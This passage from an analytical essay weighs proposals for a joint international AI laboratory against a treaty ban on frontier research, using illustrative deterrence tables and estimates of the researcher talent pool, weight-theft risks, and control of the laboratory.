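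Governments in 2026 were considering much smaller steps. In May, OpenAI said it would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). That body would govern AI rather than build it. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) called a grand bargain between the two countries "neither realistic nor desirable". Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommended a modest approach called "AI safety in parallel". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advised keeping export controls and access to American models out of the talks, but a laboratory like OpenSeek would have to settle both issues.

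### How could a laboratory discourage a violator?

A joint laboratory could discourage secret projects in three ways. If it employs the experts a secret project needs, the project is less likely to succeed. If it shares the best models with its members, they gain less from a secret project. And its staff may notice signs of a secret project that inspectors would miss, which makes detection more likely.

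In the starting case of the earlier condition, a state gained by cheating if the chance of detection was below 0.5. The table varies the chance of success and the gain, while keeping the penalty at 40 and the cost at 5. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Chance of success | Gain | Cheating pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No laboratory | 0.5 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Loss of experts halves the chance of success | 0.25 | 100 | 0.31 |
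| Shared models halve the gain | 0.5 | 50 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.25 | 50 | 0.14 |
| Shared models halve the gain but also help the violator succeed | 0.75 | 50 | 0.42 |

If inspectors have a 40 per cent chance of finding a secret project, cheating is worthwhile when there is no joint laboratory. It stops being worthwhile if the laboratory halves either the project's chance of success or the gain from it. But a member also learns from the laboratory, and in the last row this cancels out much of the laboratory's deterrent effect, so cheating is worthwhile again at the same chance of detection.

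Sharing models reduces the gain from a breakaway project only for countries that receive them. It also does more to discourage governments that fear falling behind than those that want to dominate. Equal access gives a government that joined out of fear of a rival's lead most of what it wanted, but it doesn't help one that wants an advantage over everyone else, because its rivals have the same models.

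Inside knowledge would raise the chance of detection. A rise from 40 to 55 per cent would be enough to deter the state in the first row. The designers of the 1946 atomic plan similarly hoped that people at the frontier would know what a violation looked like. Brundage suggests looking for scientists who suddenly stop publishing. Many of the leading researchers would also be working at the joint laboratory, so their colleagues would notice if several went home at once. They would be less likely to notice a team of people who had never worked there.

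### How many researchers matter?

Estimates of how many people have the skills to develop a frontier model depend on who counts as essential. The lowest comes from David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of computing power to develop one. The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies cites this figure in its notes on MIRI's draft treaty. MIRI gives estimates for wider groups.

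| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People Luan would trust to build a frontier model | Under 150 |
| Researchers critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

A member of the MIRI team guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped doing frontier work, algorithms would improve at perhaps 33 per cent of the current rate. He calls this an uncertain gut estimate. If he is right, a year's algorithmic progress would take about three years, a big delay but not a halt. Losing those researchers would not affect the supply of chips.

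A delay would also give inspectors more time. In the earlier example, a 10 per cent chance of detection each year gave them a 27 per cent chance of finding a three-year project in time. If losing the best researchers stretched the project to nine years, the chance would be 61 per cent. Nine years is the most favourable case, because construction and training take up part of a project's time and would not slow down as much.

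Money would not be the main obstacle to hiring 500 people. If each were paid a hypothetical 10 million dollars a year, the total would be 5 billion dollars a year. That is about six times what the science centre in Moscow gave out in seventeen years, but several rich governments could afford it.

Companies' experience gives some support to the idea that talent is scarce. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) suggests that Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite plenty of chips and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers. (This is Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum, not David Abecassis of MIRI.) The paper also cites DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less than the leaders. A joint laboratory that hired only famous researchers could overlook a team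 like DeepSeek's.

Nationality complicates recruitment further. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers came from or were working in countries other than the United States and China. Nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The two figures count different groups, and citations are a poor guide to who can build a frontier model. But both suggest that a joint laboratory would need many people whose home governments could offer them jobs, appeal to their loyalty or put pressure on their families.

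The guess about the top 500 also assumes that they all stop frontier work. A government planning to break away could keep some of its best people at home from the start and recall others from the laboratory later. The laboratory would do far more to hold back a state with money and chips but few experts of its own than to hold back the United States or China.

### What if AI does the research?

The MIRI team member assumed in his guess that people still did most AI research. He knew of no AI system good enough to drive progress but warned that this could change, and it has been changing quickly. In June 2026 Scher reported that the leading companies were working to automate their engineers' and researchers' jobs, although people remained important. He expected AI to do a substantial share of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. Amodei's explanation of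 the recent acceleration fits this trend.

A simple calculation shows what this does to the case for hiring people. Suppose people contribute a share h of research progress and AI systems contribute the rest. If losing the top 500 researchers cuts the human part to a third and leaves the AI part unchanged, the remaining rate of progress is

(1 − h) + h/3 = 1 − 2h/3

| Share of progress that people contribute | Rate after losing the top 500 |
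|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 25% | 83% |
| None | 100% |

If AI systems still need experts to choose problems and check results, losing those experts would slow the AI systems' work too, and the formula is too pessimistic about recruitment. The formula also assumes that the violator has models that can do research. But it is clear enough that experts matter less as AI does more of the work, and Scher concludes that once AI can do most of it, a project will need only computing power.

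A violator would then most want the laboratory's own models, which could do the work of expert researchers. Under the OpenSeek plan, both countries would have their own version of the best model. Either could run thousands of copies on secret chips to develop a better one. Employing every leading researcher in the world would not prevent this, because the laboratory would have given each member a substitute for them.

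The laboratory could reduce this danger by keeping the model files and letting members use the models only through a monitored service. It could also remove or block the models' ability to do AI research, but Scher warns that current methods for restricting what a model can do are not reliable enough. Members would lose some of the reassurance that sharing was meant to provide, since whoever controlled the service could cut them off.

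Even if AI did most of the research, hiring researchers would still be useful because they could help inspectors recognise a forbidden project and help make the laboratory's own models safe. They could do both jobs even if rival projects still had experts of their own, but this work would do less to prevent breakaway projects than finding the hidden chips.

### What if members take the knowledge home?

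A researcher who has worked at the world's best laboratory knows which methods succeed at scale, which is the knowledge a small secret team finds hardest to get. Hausenloy and colleagues would require background checks, separate teams that know only their own part of the work, and contracts that stop staff from joining similar projects afterwards. People who revealed secrets could go to prison. Brundage also considers dividing up the laboratory's discoveries so that one leaker could not reveal them all.

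These rules might stop an employee from moving to a private company. They would do little if the employee's own government wanted the knowledge, because a court in that country would be unlikely to enforce the contract. Dividing up knowledge can also hamper the work, as secrecy did in the Soviet biological programme, and staff who know only their own part are less likely to spot a violation. Brundage admits that dividing knowledge too much could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the laboratory.

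CERN is much more open than an exclusive AI laboratory would be. *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (2026) reports that 244 researchers and family members from an institute at Dubna, near Moscow, still had access to CERN's sites almost four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. A physics laboratory can decide that this contact is worth the risk. A laboratory that kept the world's most capable AI models could not allow nearly as much access, so "CERN for AI" is a misleading name for the exclusive versions.

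### What if someone steals the model?

An outsider could skip years of work by stealing the laboratory's weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. According to AI Frontiers, the best national spy agencies each have more than 1,000 people, including hackers, saboteurs and recruiters of agents. Keeping them out would require the highest of five security levels defined by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, including defences that nobody has invented yet. Connecting a model to the internet makes theft easier, and insiders are usually the weakest point.

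Supporters reply that several companies already hold valuable models with weaker protection, so one well-guarded laboratory might be an improvement. Brundage wants to reach the highest security level before pooling any advanced work. If technically feasible, Forethought would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

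That arrangement is meant to protect the project from its own members as well as from thieves. As in 1946, the United States would be both the host and the country most able to break away. Half of the project's data centres would be there, and the founding members' leaders would have kill switches in case Washington tried to seize them. The switches would work only if American technicians could not disconnect them first, and they would not affect computers the US government already had elsewhere.

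### Would outsiders have more reason to compete?

Countries left out of the laboratory would have good reason to worry. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. They think other countries must either depend on foreign AI or fall behind without it, and they propose another joint laboratory for middle-sized powers. They would probably worry more about an official monopoly than they do about American and Chinese companies.

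To win over outsiders, Forethought's proposed project would reserve 10 per cent of its equity for them, give them cheap access to its models and promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that refused to stop frontier training would be unable to trade in AI products. These are serious incentives, but outsiders could not make the members keep the promise about sovereignty once the members had overwhelmingly better AI. A promise to share models has the same weakness. China might accept some equity and still decide that relying on an American-led project was too risky.

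Bringing everyone in would remove this motive but make the laboratory slower and harder to protect. It would also let a country with a secret project use its votes to slow the laboratory down while its own project caught up, as Brundage points out. He suggests choosing some decision-makers at random, so that they have no national project to favour.

### Who would control the laboratory?

A laboratory with a monopoly on the most capable AI would give enormous power to whoever ran it. Forethought lists this among its main doubts about its own plan, along with bureaucracy and bad decisions. It argues that a coalition is still safer than one country acting alone, because each member has reason to insist on limits to the others' power. Forethought's draft treaty would forbid a model loyal to any single country or person.

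The voting rules would restrain the United States less than they seem to. If all the equity carried votes, the other eight founders together would have only 15 per cent, and they would depend on the United States choosing to obey the rules. The plan is still better than a purely American project with no limits. Whether it is better than several competing companies under ordinary regulation is much less clear, because competition also spreads power.

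### Could any laboratory build superintelligence safely?

A joint laboratory could prevent every breakaway project and still cause the disaster its members wanted to avoid. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that OpenAI's leaders raised this possibility on 30 November, writing that even if AI shared human goals perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

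Supporters of a joint laboratory reply that it could pause development. MAGIC would halt if it could not prove that its designs were safe, and Brundage expects a large lead to allow time for caution. But a pause could last only as long as the lead, so the laboratory's safety would depend partly on how well inspectors controlled everyone else. Its staff and member governments might also be reluctant to stop after putting years of work and a lot of money into building the next model. The MIRI team member thinks a supervised project would be safer than today's race but would still run an unacceptable risk of losing control.

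### MIRI's alternative

MIRI would ban the dangerous research for everyone and monitor the researchers, rather than hire them to do it in a joint laboratory. Under the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, inspectors could use interviews and resident auditors, and could monitor where former researchers live and work. Members would have to stop their citizens from helping with forbidden research in any country. They would also fund safer jobs for former AI developers, which MIRI says would make it more expensive for a rogue state to hire them. The job funding resembles the redirection programmes, and it would be just as hard to show that the jobs had kept anyone out of secret work.

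Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut total research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, a larger reduction than hiring the top 500 people would achieve. But such a law mainly deters people and companies who expect their government to enforce it. In a covert programme, the government orders the research and protects the staff, so the programmes that most worry treaty designers are also the most likely to continue.

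Unlike a joint laboratory, a ban would not train people at the frontier or give every member a better starting point for a breakaway project. Inspectors could still learn a good deal from watching the small group of leading researchers. The main disadvantage of a ban is that members would have only existing models, so a violator that built a forbidden one would gain a bigger advantage. Governments would also have to watch thousands of people who had done nothing wrong, and Scher warns that some governments could use such powers for political repression.

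Inspectors might gradually lose track of what a secret project could achieve. A small, closely supervised "shadow" project, with only as many chips as a covert one might have, could help them keep up. The MIRI team member is undecided about the idea, which sometimes reminds him of ordinary security testing and sometimes of chasing "a ghost off of a cliff". Inspectors would learn from it what to look for, and it would not employ hundreds of leading researchers or give members better models. But it would still create the dangerous methods that the treaty was supposed to prevent, and somebody could steal them.
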